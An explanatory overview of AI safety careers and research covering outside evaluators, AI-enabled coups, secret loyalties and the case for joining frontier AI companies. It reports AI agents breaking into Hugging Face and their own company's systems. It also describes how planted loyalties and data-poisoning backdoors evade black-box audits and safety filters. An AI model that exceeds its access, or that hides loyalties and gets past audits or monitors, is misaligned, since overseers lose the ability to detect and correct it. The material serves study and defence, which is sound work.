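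The steps take little effort to try, but the evidence has limits. All five models came from Anthropic, whose fellowship programme funded the work. The tasks forced a trade-off between safety and low costs, so higher safety scores also meant higher costs. The remedy brought teams back to the choice a single agent would have made, which is an improvement only if that choice was good.

### Independent evaluators

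A developer knows its models best but has a financial interest in finding them safe, so independent evaluators provide a second opinion. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that they would automate AI research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined a private version of the report along with other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

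An outsider could hardly have reached that judgement from public information. But the company can limit both what the evaluator sees and what it publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers move faster, is respectable. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

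After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The investigators took no payment, and OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what its agents had done. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repetition. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, but the investigators could describe their terms and note where it had made an important redaction.

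On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", shortly after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Anthropic began giving a METR team such access in October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they assess.

OpenAI took a more modest first step. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce gets six weeks, and says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, may request redactions, and bars Transluce from publishing results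 on models that only OpenAI uses. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Critics told NPR that this fell well short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilots don't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, though the pilots could still grow into what he promised.

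An evaluator that refuses payment from a company avoids one kind of pressure, but the company may still not invite it back after a harsh report. The best safeguard in the current agreements is the right to report what the company refused to provide or confirm. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report a refusal to confirm. These rights make it harder for a company to hide a bad result without anyone knowing, though the missing evidence stays hidden.

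### Universities, nonprofits and companies

A researcher could often work on the same problem in any of three settings, which differ in computing power (compute), access to models, and who decides what gets published. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual groups vary a good deal.

| | University | Nonprofit | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Usually the least, though enough for many experiments on existing models | Depends on donors; a company may pay for it during an assessment | The most, though safety teams compete with other teams for it |
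| Access | Models that anyone can download or fine-tune through a paid service | The same, plus internal models where a company agrees | Internal models, training data and records of how the company uses its models |
| Freedom to publish | No company approval needed for independent work | The same for independent work, but often redactions in return for access | The company decides |

Work on emergent misalignment shows how differences in access affect research. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, could study a version of GPT-4o without safety training and look inside the model. Outsiders can fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service but can't see its internal workings. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Bonn, used four models that anyone can download. By amplifying single features, the researchers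 made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the likely origin of those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Their study came a year after OpenAI's, but other researchers can check it without a company's permission.

Researchers at AI companies can get their work adopted most directly, since they can talk to the people who train the models. Their freedom to work with outsiders depends on their employer. After OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety staff, they wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, urging the company to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and outside evaluators often rely on someone inside the company in this way.

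Collaboration can combine some of these advantages. Srinivasan, who works at Harvard, wrote *Aligning AI Teams* with co-authors who include two Anthropic employees. The best place for a researcher to work depends largely on what the project needs. A study of how a company monitors its own agents requires inside access, even if that means accepting redactions. A study like Betley's needs only a model that outsiders can fine-tune, so a researcher who can do it at a university or nonprofit gives up little by staying outside and remains free to publish unwelcome results.

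## Technical work that makes it harder for a few people to control AI

An AI system that reliably does what its operator wants could still help that operator seize power. Preventing this takes some technical work beyond ordinary safety research. Most of it is at an early stage, so newcomers can still shape it, but there is little evidence yet about which parts will succeed.

### How AI could remove the checks on power

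Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It identifies three risk factors, each of which would remove a different check on people who want power.

An AI workforce could be loyal to an institution's leaders. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, but AI systems that replaced them might not refuse. This loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders.

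Generals might reject a robot that openly obeyed an AI company's chief executive, but their inspections would miss a secret loyalty. The executive could have one generation of AI systems plant that loyalty in the next, long before the army bought anything.

If many groups have equally good AI, each can resist the others. Exclusive access to the most powerful AI would remove that check. Access could narrow because fewer companies can afford to compete, or because AI systems replace the researchers inside a company who now use its best models.

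| Risk factor | Check it removes | Technical work that could help restore the check |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to leaders | People's ability to refuse orders | Law-following AI; tests of model specifications |
| Secret loyalties | Inspection by outsiders | Alignment audits; security of training and models |
| Exclusive access | Rivals' ability to resist | Wider sharing of access; AI tools for reasoning and coordination |

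No AI-enabled coup has happened, so all of this is a forecast. But history suggests that a plotter wouldn't need to automate a whole army. 80,000 Hours cites successful coups by 60 troops in Dahomey in 1967 and by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Such small forces succeed when the rest of the army doesn't intervene. Coups in mature democracies are very rare, but Forethought argues that AI could change that.

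### Rules that hold even against the operator

Law-following AI obeys the law even when its operator orders it to break it, much as a soldier can refuse an illegal command. Developers can build it by writing this rule into the model specification (the document describing how the model should behave), training the model to comply, and testing whether it does.

The law is often least clear when it matters most. Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders drones to surround the legislature. The attorney general calls the order legal, and no court has ruled on it. Forethought considers three ways an AI system could decide what to do:

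- It could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but this would give the writers far too much power.
- It could act on its prediction of what a committee, such as a court, would decide. The committee could then stage a coup itself.
- It could interpret the text on its own, but somebody might find a loophole that no one had foreseen.

Forethought doesn't endorse any of these outright. It most firmly recommends testing the rules against a huge number of unusual cases before anyone relies on them.

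The law may not prohibit planting a secret loyalty in a model, so a specification needs a separate rule against it. A ruler who already controls the legislature can also change the law, so law-following AI protects better against a sudden seizure of power than against a gradual one.

This work is still mostly theoretical. 80,000 Hours names *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, as the main publication. The paper lists topics for further research. Both lawyers and engineers can contribute. The Institute for Law & AI is among the few organisations that 80,000 Hours lists as interested in AI-enabled concentration of power.

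Testing specifications is easier to start. Testers write scenarios in which someone needs the model's help to seize power, then check what the specification requires and what the model does. The developer can rewrite the specification if it doesn't cover the case, or improve the training if the specification is clear but the model doesn't follow it. A determined user may still trick a model that otherwise behaves well. Developers have no reliable fix for this, so Forethought advises them to deploy such systems more cautiously.

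AI companies already train models to refuse many harmful requests, so the basic methods exist. But Forethought noted in 2025 that the companies' rules weren't designed with coups in mind, and it wants several independent groups to test them. An outsider can start by testing the public version of a model against any specification its company has published. The models that companies use only internally matter most, because they could help build their successors, but it is harder for outsiders to get access to them.

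These rules are especially hard to apply to AI research. Someone who studies alignment audits has to plant hidden aims in test models, just as a conspirator would, so a model that always refused to help would also block legitimate researchers. Forethought suggests that the model could help but keep a log, which reviewers would later compare with the person's official duties. Alternatively, it could require several people to approve the work first, with more approvals for projects that use a lot of computing power.

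### Looking for secret loyalties

A model could follow its specification in every test and still have a secret loyalty, so developers also need alignment audits. An auditor can examine a model's behaviour, its internal activity or its training data. Audits of behaviour alone, known as black-box audits, need the least cooperation from the developer.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind test of auditing. They gave a model a hidden objective, and teams with different levels of access to the model tried to find it. Teams could recover the objective with sparse autoencoders, the tool that OpenAI's researchers used to find the "toxic persona". Asking the model directly was much less useful, though accounts differ on how much less. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) puts the success rate at zero under realistic conditions, while *A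 Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) calls the results mixed.

Lamerton and Roger then tested whether audits could detect a model's loyalty to a particular person. They trained three sizes of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician. The models did this only with users who already held extreme views of the right kind, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of suitable test conversations, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

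Black-box audits mostly failed to detect the loyalty. The researchers tried five standard techniques, and none worked when the auditors knew only that a loyalty might exist, or when they were also told which situations triggered it. When the auditors knew the name of the politician the model was loyal to, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time on one model, and most techniques still found nothing. An automated auditing agent did no better until it was given both the name and the situation, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

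An auditor could test every combination of beneficiary and situation, but with 50 possible beneficiaries, 200 situations and 20 test conversations for each combination, that would take 200,000 conversations. The audit would still miss any loyalty that nobody had thought of.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight was bad, five of the seven rated most suspicious were bad. When one in 32 was bad, one of the three rated most suspicious was bad. The samples are tiny, but a single suspicious example is enough to start an investigation.

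A real attacker could leave much less evidence. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. The same number worked on the smallest model tested and on the largest, which was about 20 times bigger. If a developer trained a model on 100 million documents and 250 were malicious, a random sample of 100 would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including any of them. The developer could screen every document instead, but if the screening wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000, the 250 would be hidden among about 100,000 false alarms.

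Simple backdoors are probably the worst case for the defender. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, the loyalty took far more training examples to instil than a backdoor with a fixed trigger, which gives the defender more to find. But *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that harmless-looking data can also pass on hidden traits, so reading the data isn't a complete defence.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a paper by Joe Kwon and colleagues that the agenda summarises, argues that defenders can exploit the fact that a secret loyalty has to favour somebody. An auditor can compare how a model treats that person with how it treats similar people. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended, and nobody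 has shown otherwise, but such comparisons should reveal this kind of bias.

Auditing for secret loyalties is an active but young line of research. The next steps include building test models with broader loyalties, trying existing backdoor detectors on them, and learning to remove a loyalty without knowing what triggers it. Lamerton works at Formation Research, a small group, and he and Kwon supervise newcomers through MATS, a research mentoring programme. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Forethought calls a rough note, suggests projects for machine-learning researchers who would rather prevent loyalties than detect them.

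### Securing the training process

Security work aims to prevent anyone from planting a loyalty in a model. It has to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and the data and code that produced them. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish keeping these secret from keeping them free of tampering. The research organisation RAND has a framework for protecting against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for tampering.

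Senior insiders are the hardest people to guard against, because they can demand access that a hacker would have to steal. Some defences resemble those banks use against fraud. Different teams can control different stages of training, so that no one person can alter the whole process, and several people can review every code change.

A developer can also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ends and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. Altering the weights changes their fingerprint, so a later check would expose the tampering. The fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that somebody introduced during training, which only audits or controls on the training itself could catch.

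Insiders could also misuse a version of the model that has no safeguards. Researchers sometimes need such versions, but a company can log their use and require more than one person to approve access. The company also has to protect its monitoring systems. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 doctored training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. Buying monitoring from an independent supplier makes it harder for one insider to compromise both the model and its monitor.

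The most realistic way to test these defenses is to have a team attack them. Forethought recommends that a designated group try to obtain a model without safeguards and to plant a secret loyalty in a model, under conditions as close as possible to a real attempt. Companies' own security engineers could do much of this work, with help from outside specialists.

Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of defence: secure infrastructure, checks on training data, audits of the model, and monitoring during use. They call all four "significantly underdeveloped" and doubt that market incentives will lead to enough progress. Their recommendations are mostly for the US government, but someone still has to invent and build the defences.

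A chief executive could order staff to remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people seize power only when an easy opportunity arises, so even removable safeguards would prevent some attempts. It is also harder to justify removing safeguards that barely slow researchers down, so making them less disruptive is a useful engineering project. These arguments are good for an opportunist but weaker for a determined leader whose staff are mostly obedient AI systems, because the safeguards partly depend on employees who would object.

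### Who should have access to powerful AI

Sharing access to AI reduces the advantage any one group can gain, but some abilities are too dangerous to give to everyone. Forethought would therefore give different groups access to different abilities. AI that is good at planning and strategy should usually be public. Hacking abilities should go first to the people who secure critical systems. Employees and outside auditors should have the best AI for doing AI research, so that nobody can give an AI a secret loyalty too sophisticated for them to find. Military research should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it.

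Under Project Glasswing, The Next Web reports, Anthropic already keeps the weights of its cyber models to itself but gives organisations it has vetted early access to find and fix security flaws. Engineers can build the systems such arrangements need, such as ones that check who is using a model and keep records that several independent groups can inspect.

Publishing the weights goes much further, because anyone with enough computing power can then run, study and modify the model without the developer's permission. This became the subject of a public dispute in July 2026, after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American ones. Many companies feared that the US government would restrict such models and signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) lists 235 signatories, including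 OpenAI, which joined late. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

The letter argues that open weights prevent a few companies from controlling a critical technology, because customers can leave a supplier without losing what they have built, and outside researchers can look for faults that a closed developer might miss or hide. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of the weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

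In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that open weights widen access and often increase competition, and he opposed a ban. But he rejected the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even if all went well. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

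Both sides have commercial interests: many signatories sell chips, computing or services that people use with open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The evidence partly supports each side. Open weights help research, since Lamerton and Roger could not have run the same experiment without them. But open weights also let anyone make a disloyal copy of a model and pass it on.

Open weights have a more basic limit as a remedy for extreme concentration, because they can't spread control of a model that nobody releases. Amodei warns that the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A company can likewise publish its second-best model and keep the best for its own executives. Even when a model is released, someone who downloads it still needs computing power to run many copies. Open weights therefore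 seem most useful for preventing everyday dependence on a few suppliers, and most dangerous where one malicious user could do enormous harm. Developers can decide better whether to release a model by testing what it can do than by following a general preference for openness or secrecy.

A more radical objection is that concentrating control of AI would make the world safer. 80,000 Hours accepts that a sole developer would face less pressure to neglect safety, that one dominant country would have no equally powerful rival to fight, and that fewer people could misuse AI to make bioweapons. But it points out that the contest to become the sole developer could be very dangerous, because everyone else would have a lot to lose.

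Forethought adds that a single project would be hard to check. Nobody outside it would understand its technology as well as insiders do, and the AI systems it used for its own audits might share the hidden loyalty. With several developers, each company's AI systems could monitor the others'.

The objection is strongest for abilities such as designing weapons, where every additional user adds danger. Even there, a laboratory could restrict a dangerous model to 20 scientists and still let auditors, legislators and a court see how they use it. This would keep much of the safety benefit of restricted access without giving one person control.

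### AI tools for reasoning and coordination

People can resist a concentration of power only if they notice it in time and can act together. AI could help them by checking claims, explaining complicated proposals and finding terms that different groups would accept. In the fictional merger between Apex AI and its rival, the companies' own assistants persuaded citizens to support the deal. A simple tool could put the same question to models from several unrelated developers and show where the answers differed. If only the merging companies' models gave answers in favour of the deal, voters and legislators would have reason to be suspicious.

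The tool needs independent models and ease of use as much as clever design. It would fail if all the models had learned from similar data, if one company supplied the technology behind them, or if people didn't use it.

Rose Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an 80,000 Hours interview that she was excited about tools for making sense of the world, and about giving several branches of government access to the best AI. *AI tools for existential security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, gives an overview of the area, and the Future of Life Foundation has run a fellowship on AI for human reasoning. Building these tools suits software developers who have no access to a frontier company's models. It is also the least well defined of the options, and the case for it still depends more on argument than on evidence that such tools change decisions.

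### How this work could backfire

Efforts to prevent concentration of control could make it more likely. 80,000 Hours warns that publicising how a small group could seize power may give ideas to people who want to do so. If everyone suspects everyone else of planning a power grab, some may try to seize power first. A measure that restrains one group can also strengthen another. For example, government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for executives to seize power but may make it easier for officials.

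A detailed study of how to stage a coup could help a would-be dictator more than a better alignment audit would. *AI-Enabled Coups* carries some of this risk because it includes several step-by-step scenarios. The risk is probably modest, since the people best placed to act on these scenarios, such as heads of state and chief executives, could think of the general idea without help.

Research on secret loyalties poses a harder problem, because testing a detector requires a model that has one. When a reader raised this in a discussion of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, one of its authors suggested that researchers could publish what they learn from such models without explaining how they made the models. That would keep the method from attackers but also make the results harder for other researchers to check.

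Designers of safeguards can divide access among several groups so that power doesn't simply move from companies to governments. A monitoring system might send its records to the company's board, an outside auditor and legislators from more than one party. No single recipient could then hide what the records contained or use them alone.

Because of these risks, and because nobody yet knows which remedies work, 80,000 Hours advises most people only to keep concentration of power in mind for now. But it thinks direct work is probably the best option for people who are well placed to contribute. The research agenda and the MATS projects suggest that work on secret loyalties, at least, has grown since 80,000 Hours assessed the field's size in 2025.

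Keeping the risk in mind can change how someone does an ordinary safety or security job. An engineer who designs access controls for a company's best model will usually plan for hackers and careless colleagues, but can also ask whether the controls would stop the person who runs the company.

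## Taking a job inside a frontier AI company

Frontier AI companies own the most capable models and decide how to train and release them. Someone who wants those models to be safer can take a job there, but they risk helping to build what they are worried about.

### Three kinds of job

Safety staff test models for dangerous behaviour, look for ways to align or contain them, and write the conditions a model has to meet before release. Capabilities staff make models more powerful, for example by training larger ones or improving the algorithms. Security, operations and communications staff support both groups.

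Jobs at a frontier AI company vary a good deal in their effects. A security engineer who prevents model theft reduces risk even at a careless company, while a press officer mostly helps the company succeed, which is good only if its success is good for the world. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) draws this contrast and recommends avoiding jobs in business, marketing, fundraising and general operations unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders.

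Applicants don't always end up in the kind of job they wanted. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles.

### The argument for joining and who accepts it

The argument has four premises:

1. These companies will build the AI systems that decide how things turn out.
2. Their staff can change what they build.
3. A safety-minded employee will act differently from whoever would otherwise have the job.
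4. The gain in safety outweighs the help the employee gives to the race.

80,000 Hours accepts the argument for some people and some jobs, and sums up its advice as "it's complicated". Most of the advice dates from an August 2024 revision. In announcing it, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) said that events of the previous year had made them more concerned about these jobs. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

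Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, takes a similar view in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He considers the companies among the best places to do alignment research and get it into products. But he wants applicants to have a concrete plan and to question their motives, because it is very convenient to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous company that pays well.

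*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises everyone against joining a frontier AI company. It argues that the companies are racing towards superhuman AI with no workable plan for aligning it, and that most of their safety work helps them continue or gives them an excuse to.

### Will these companies build the decisive systems?

Frontier AI companies have the best models and enormous computing power, so they seem likely to keep leading AI development unless a government takes over the work or an international agreement stops it. Todd thinks much of the disagreement about joining them comes from different expectations about where AI development is heading. People who expect catastrophe and consider alignment hopeless want an indefinite pause, which a job at a company doesn't bring closer. Those who think development will continue and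 probably turn out well would rather improve the odds from inside.

According to the Forum post, a pause is possible because many policymakers are privately worried, the American public supports regulation, and a crisis could change policy quickly. If no pause happens, somebody will still have to make the models safer. In a reply on LessWrong, *Given the above, are there any lines of reasoning*, a commenter asks how anyone will align AI if the leading companies have no alignment researchers. This concern applies even if these companies aren't certain to succeed, as long as their success is likely enough to prepare for.

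### Who controls Anthropic

Whether staff can change what a company builds depends partly on who has authority over the company. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded after disagreements about safety, set out an unusual division of power when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Zinner's account of the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

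| Holder | Formal power |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, through one shared vote | Cast 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors |
| Owners of ordinary shares, including the public | Share the remaining 49.9% |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Have no vote on their special shares, except where the law requires one |
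| Employees other than the founders | Vote on "certain limited matters" through a special class of shares |

If every other shareholder opposed the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the conditions on their vote. If most of the founders can't agree, their vote follows the split among the ordinary shares. Their vote lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

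The trust is meant to be independent. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. Its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, according to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They therefore act mainly through the directors they choose.

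In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the employees' special shares matter most when employees and founders agree, and they don't let employees overrule the founders.

### What influence is left to an ordinary employee

An employee has no vote on releases or company strategy, but makes many decisions that directors never see. An engineer who writes a test for hidden aims in a model may choose which behaviours it covers and how many warnings trigger a review. Executives can still ignore the results, but if the test doesn't cover a behaviour, it can't warn them about it.

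The case for working at a careless company depends on this kind of influence. Redwood Research has argued that even ten concerned people inside such a company could do a lot of good. Todd finds this plausible because the first few precautions are usually the easiest and most useful. Suppose a company has neglected 20 precautions, and the best five would bring half the benefit of all 20. A small team that got those five adopted would do a lot of good, even though the company would still be far from safe.

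Changing the company's direction is much harder. According to the Forum post, a newcomer would have to gain influence without absorbing the company's outlook, then push against its financial incentives and survive the backlash. Good colleagues may not be enough either. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in the autumn of 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He still thinks the leading companies do too little about the risks.

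Employees also have influence because the company needs their work, and they can withhold it by refusing tasks or resigning. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a 2026 message to people at these companies, warns that this influence may disappear soon. Todd told Qureshi that a single company could end up with an AI workforce bigger than today's entire human workforce. Its executives would then depend much less on their staff.

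### Scarce and crowded roles

How much an employee adds also depends on who would otherwise have the job. Suppose a company needs a security specialist who understands how someone might tamper with a model's training. If the best candidate declines, there is a 40% chance that the post stays empty, and the runner-up would do 70% as well. With the best candidate's output set at 100, the gain from accepting is

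0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58.

If a candidate turns down a press job with hundreds of good applicants, the chance that it stays vacant might be 2%, and the runner-up might do it 97% as well. Taking the job then adds about 5% of the value of the candidate's work there (0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 3). This estimate leaves out what the runner-up and the candidate would do elsewhere.

80,000 Hours argues that "someone else would do it anyway" is a weak excuse for capabilities work. A job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next person. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so one more recruit probably means more work gets done. 80,000 Hours adds that there is a common-sense moral case against doing harmful work even if it would happen anyway.

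The excuse that someone else would do the job anyway is also hard to reconcile with the argument for joining. An engineer would have to add no more to the models' capabilities than another applicant would, but do more to make them safer. This is possible, because equally skilled people can have different values. But the company hires and promotes for skill, and most capabilities jobs offer few chances to act on those values. A safety job is a more reliable way to contribute something a replacement wouldn't.

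### Pressure from colleagues and from equity

Someone who joins with different values from their colleagues may not keep them after years at the company. Todd warns that people become more like those they work with. 80,000 Hours doubts that many will reverse their views completely, but points out that the staff who praise a company's good work, however honest, already believed in it. Colleagues sometimes change a person's mind with good arguments, and it is hard for that person to tell whether they were persuaded or just became more like the people around them.

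Money adds to the pressure because AI companies pay partly in equity, usually shares that employees earn over several years. Someone due to receive $3 million of shares in equal parts over three years gives up $2 million by leaving after one. Equity also creates a conflict of interest that can make it harder to work later for a government or an independent evaluator. Before May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed.

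Anthropic's planned IPO could make it easier or harder for employees to act on safety concerns. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted in June 2026 that it might let employees sell shares they had already earned. Selling would give them savings to live on if they quit, but if they kept their shares, the price would remind them daily how much money a delayed product might lose them.

Todd suggests writing down in advance what would make a person leave or reconsider, and sharing it with friends who will speak up. A useful commitment has to be specific, such as "I will look for another job if my team goes six months without the computing power it was promised." A vague one, such as "I will leave if the company becomes irresponsible," is easy to reinterpret. 80,000 Hours also advises keeping savings and friends outside the company.

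People who resist the pressure often leave. Todd observes that employees who disagree with a company's mission tend to last only a couple of years, and that nearly everyone at OpenAI who was especially worried about safety has quit. Someone who joins a company they distrust should therefore estimate their impact over about two years. Todd thinks most people should choose a company whose mission they share, but he is also scared of a world where no one working at the top companies worries about safety.

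### Does one employee speed up the race?

An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours compared one extra capabilities researcher with the roughly 6,000 authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. By this comparison, one person adds about a 6,000th to capabilities research. But most authors at such a conference don't work at frontier companies, and a researcher at one probably has more effect.

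A rough calculation shows how much one hire might speed up AI development. Suppose one company with 2,000 research staff sets the pace for the field, and 1% more staff makes it only 0.5% faster because computing power also limits progress. One more average researcher then speeds up the field by 0.025%. Over three years, this brings dangerous systems forward by about 6.6 hours. If 1,000 people work on safety, they lose about 0.75 person-years in total.

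The estimate could easily be too low. A researcher with 20 times the average effect would take 15 person-years from the safety field. The lost hours also come at the end, when researchers can study models much like the dangerous ones, so each hour may be more useful than usual. And someone who helps AI do AI research may speed up the work by far more than one person's share. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making that kind of self-improvement the core of its business plan.

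Small effects also add up when many people follow the same advice. If 500 people joined the company's research staff because each would bring dangerous systems only a few hours closer, together they would bring those systems about four months closer.

Some people argue that developing AI quickly can reduce risk. If research pauses while chips keep accumulating, progress could later jump faster and more dangerously. They also argue that a careful company might need to stay ahead of careless ones. 80,000 Hours takes both arguments seriously, but notes that Sam Altman undermined OpenAI's use of the chip argument by trying to increase the supply of chips. Any company that considers itself careful can make the argument for staying ahead.

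According to the Forum post, the most reckless company sets the pace of AI development. If that is right, the case against working at a more careful company is weaker, because speeding up a company that is behind matters less unless the leader speeds up in response.

An average safety researcher seems to speed up AI development so little that useful work would outweigh the harm. On these assumptions, an average capabilities researcher also does little harm, but contributes almost nothing directly to safety to offset it.

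### A capabilities engineer who plans to move to safety later

Suppose an engineer could do eight useful years of safety work starting now, but instead spends the first three on capabilities at a frontier company to learn how the best teams work. The remaining five years then have to replace all eight and make up for the 0.75 person-years lost to the speed-up. Even if the engineer is certain to switch to safety, the experience has to make them 1.75 times as productive (8.75 ÷ 5). If the chance of switching is only 50%, that rises to at least 3.5 times.

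In this example the delay and the risk of never switching matter much more than the speed-up. Shorter training can be worthwhile. Todd reckons that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work time in four or five years.

Opinions differ on how much people learn at a frontier company. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists a job at one among the best ways to gain practical research and engineering skills, and notes that people respect the opinions of former staff. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that anyone good enough to get a machine-learning research job there can already do good research elsewhere, and that high turnover and scarce mentoring make these companies poor places to learn. That seems right for experienced researchers, who can usually start on safety now. Taking the job to build skills makes more sense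 for an engineer whom no safety team will yet hire, since it wouldn't replace eight years of safety work. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule this out, but worries that people can use such reasoning to justify unethical choices and advises looking hard for another way to learn.

### A safety researcher whose work helps sell the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It was developed to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots far easier to sell. According to the Forum post, this is typical of safety work at these companies, where even tests for dangerous abilities can become targets for improving the next model. Todd agrees that safety research sometimes speeds up AI, but thinks racing ahead without it would be worse.

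A researcher who makes a coding assistant follow instructions more faithfully probably adds little to safety or sales, because the company would fund that work anyway. The researcher would probably add more by testing whether the assistant behaves differently when there are no signs of monitoring, because that work is less likely to happen otherwise.

Companies adopt methods more readily when the methods help their products, so commercial value isn't always a drawback. But if a company wouldn't fund a project that had no effect on sales, and the project is useful for safety only if the company keeps scaling up its models, a researcher has good reason to suspect that it is mainly product development.

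### Have insiders changed a company's decisions?

Good evidence of employee influence would show what a company planned, what its employees did about it, and what the company did instead, preferably at some sacrifice. It would also rule out other explanations, such as pressure from customers or regulators, and show that the company kept its word. Few cases come close to this standard. The table lists the main documented cases, most of which come from 80,000 Hours.

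| Case | What happened | What it implies about safety-minded staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive, 2023 | The board fired Altman, allegedly for dishonesty. He returned after employees threatened to leave. | Employees can overturn a board's decision, but here they weakened a check on the chief executive. |
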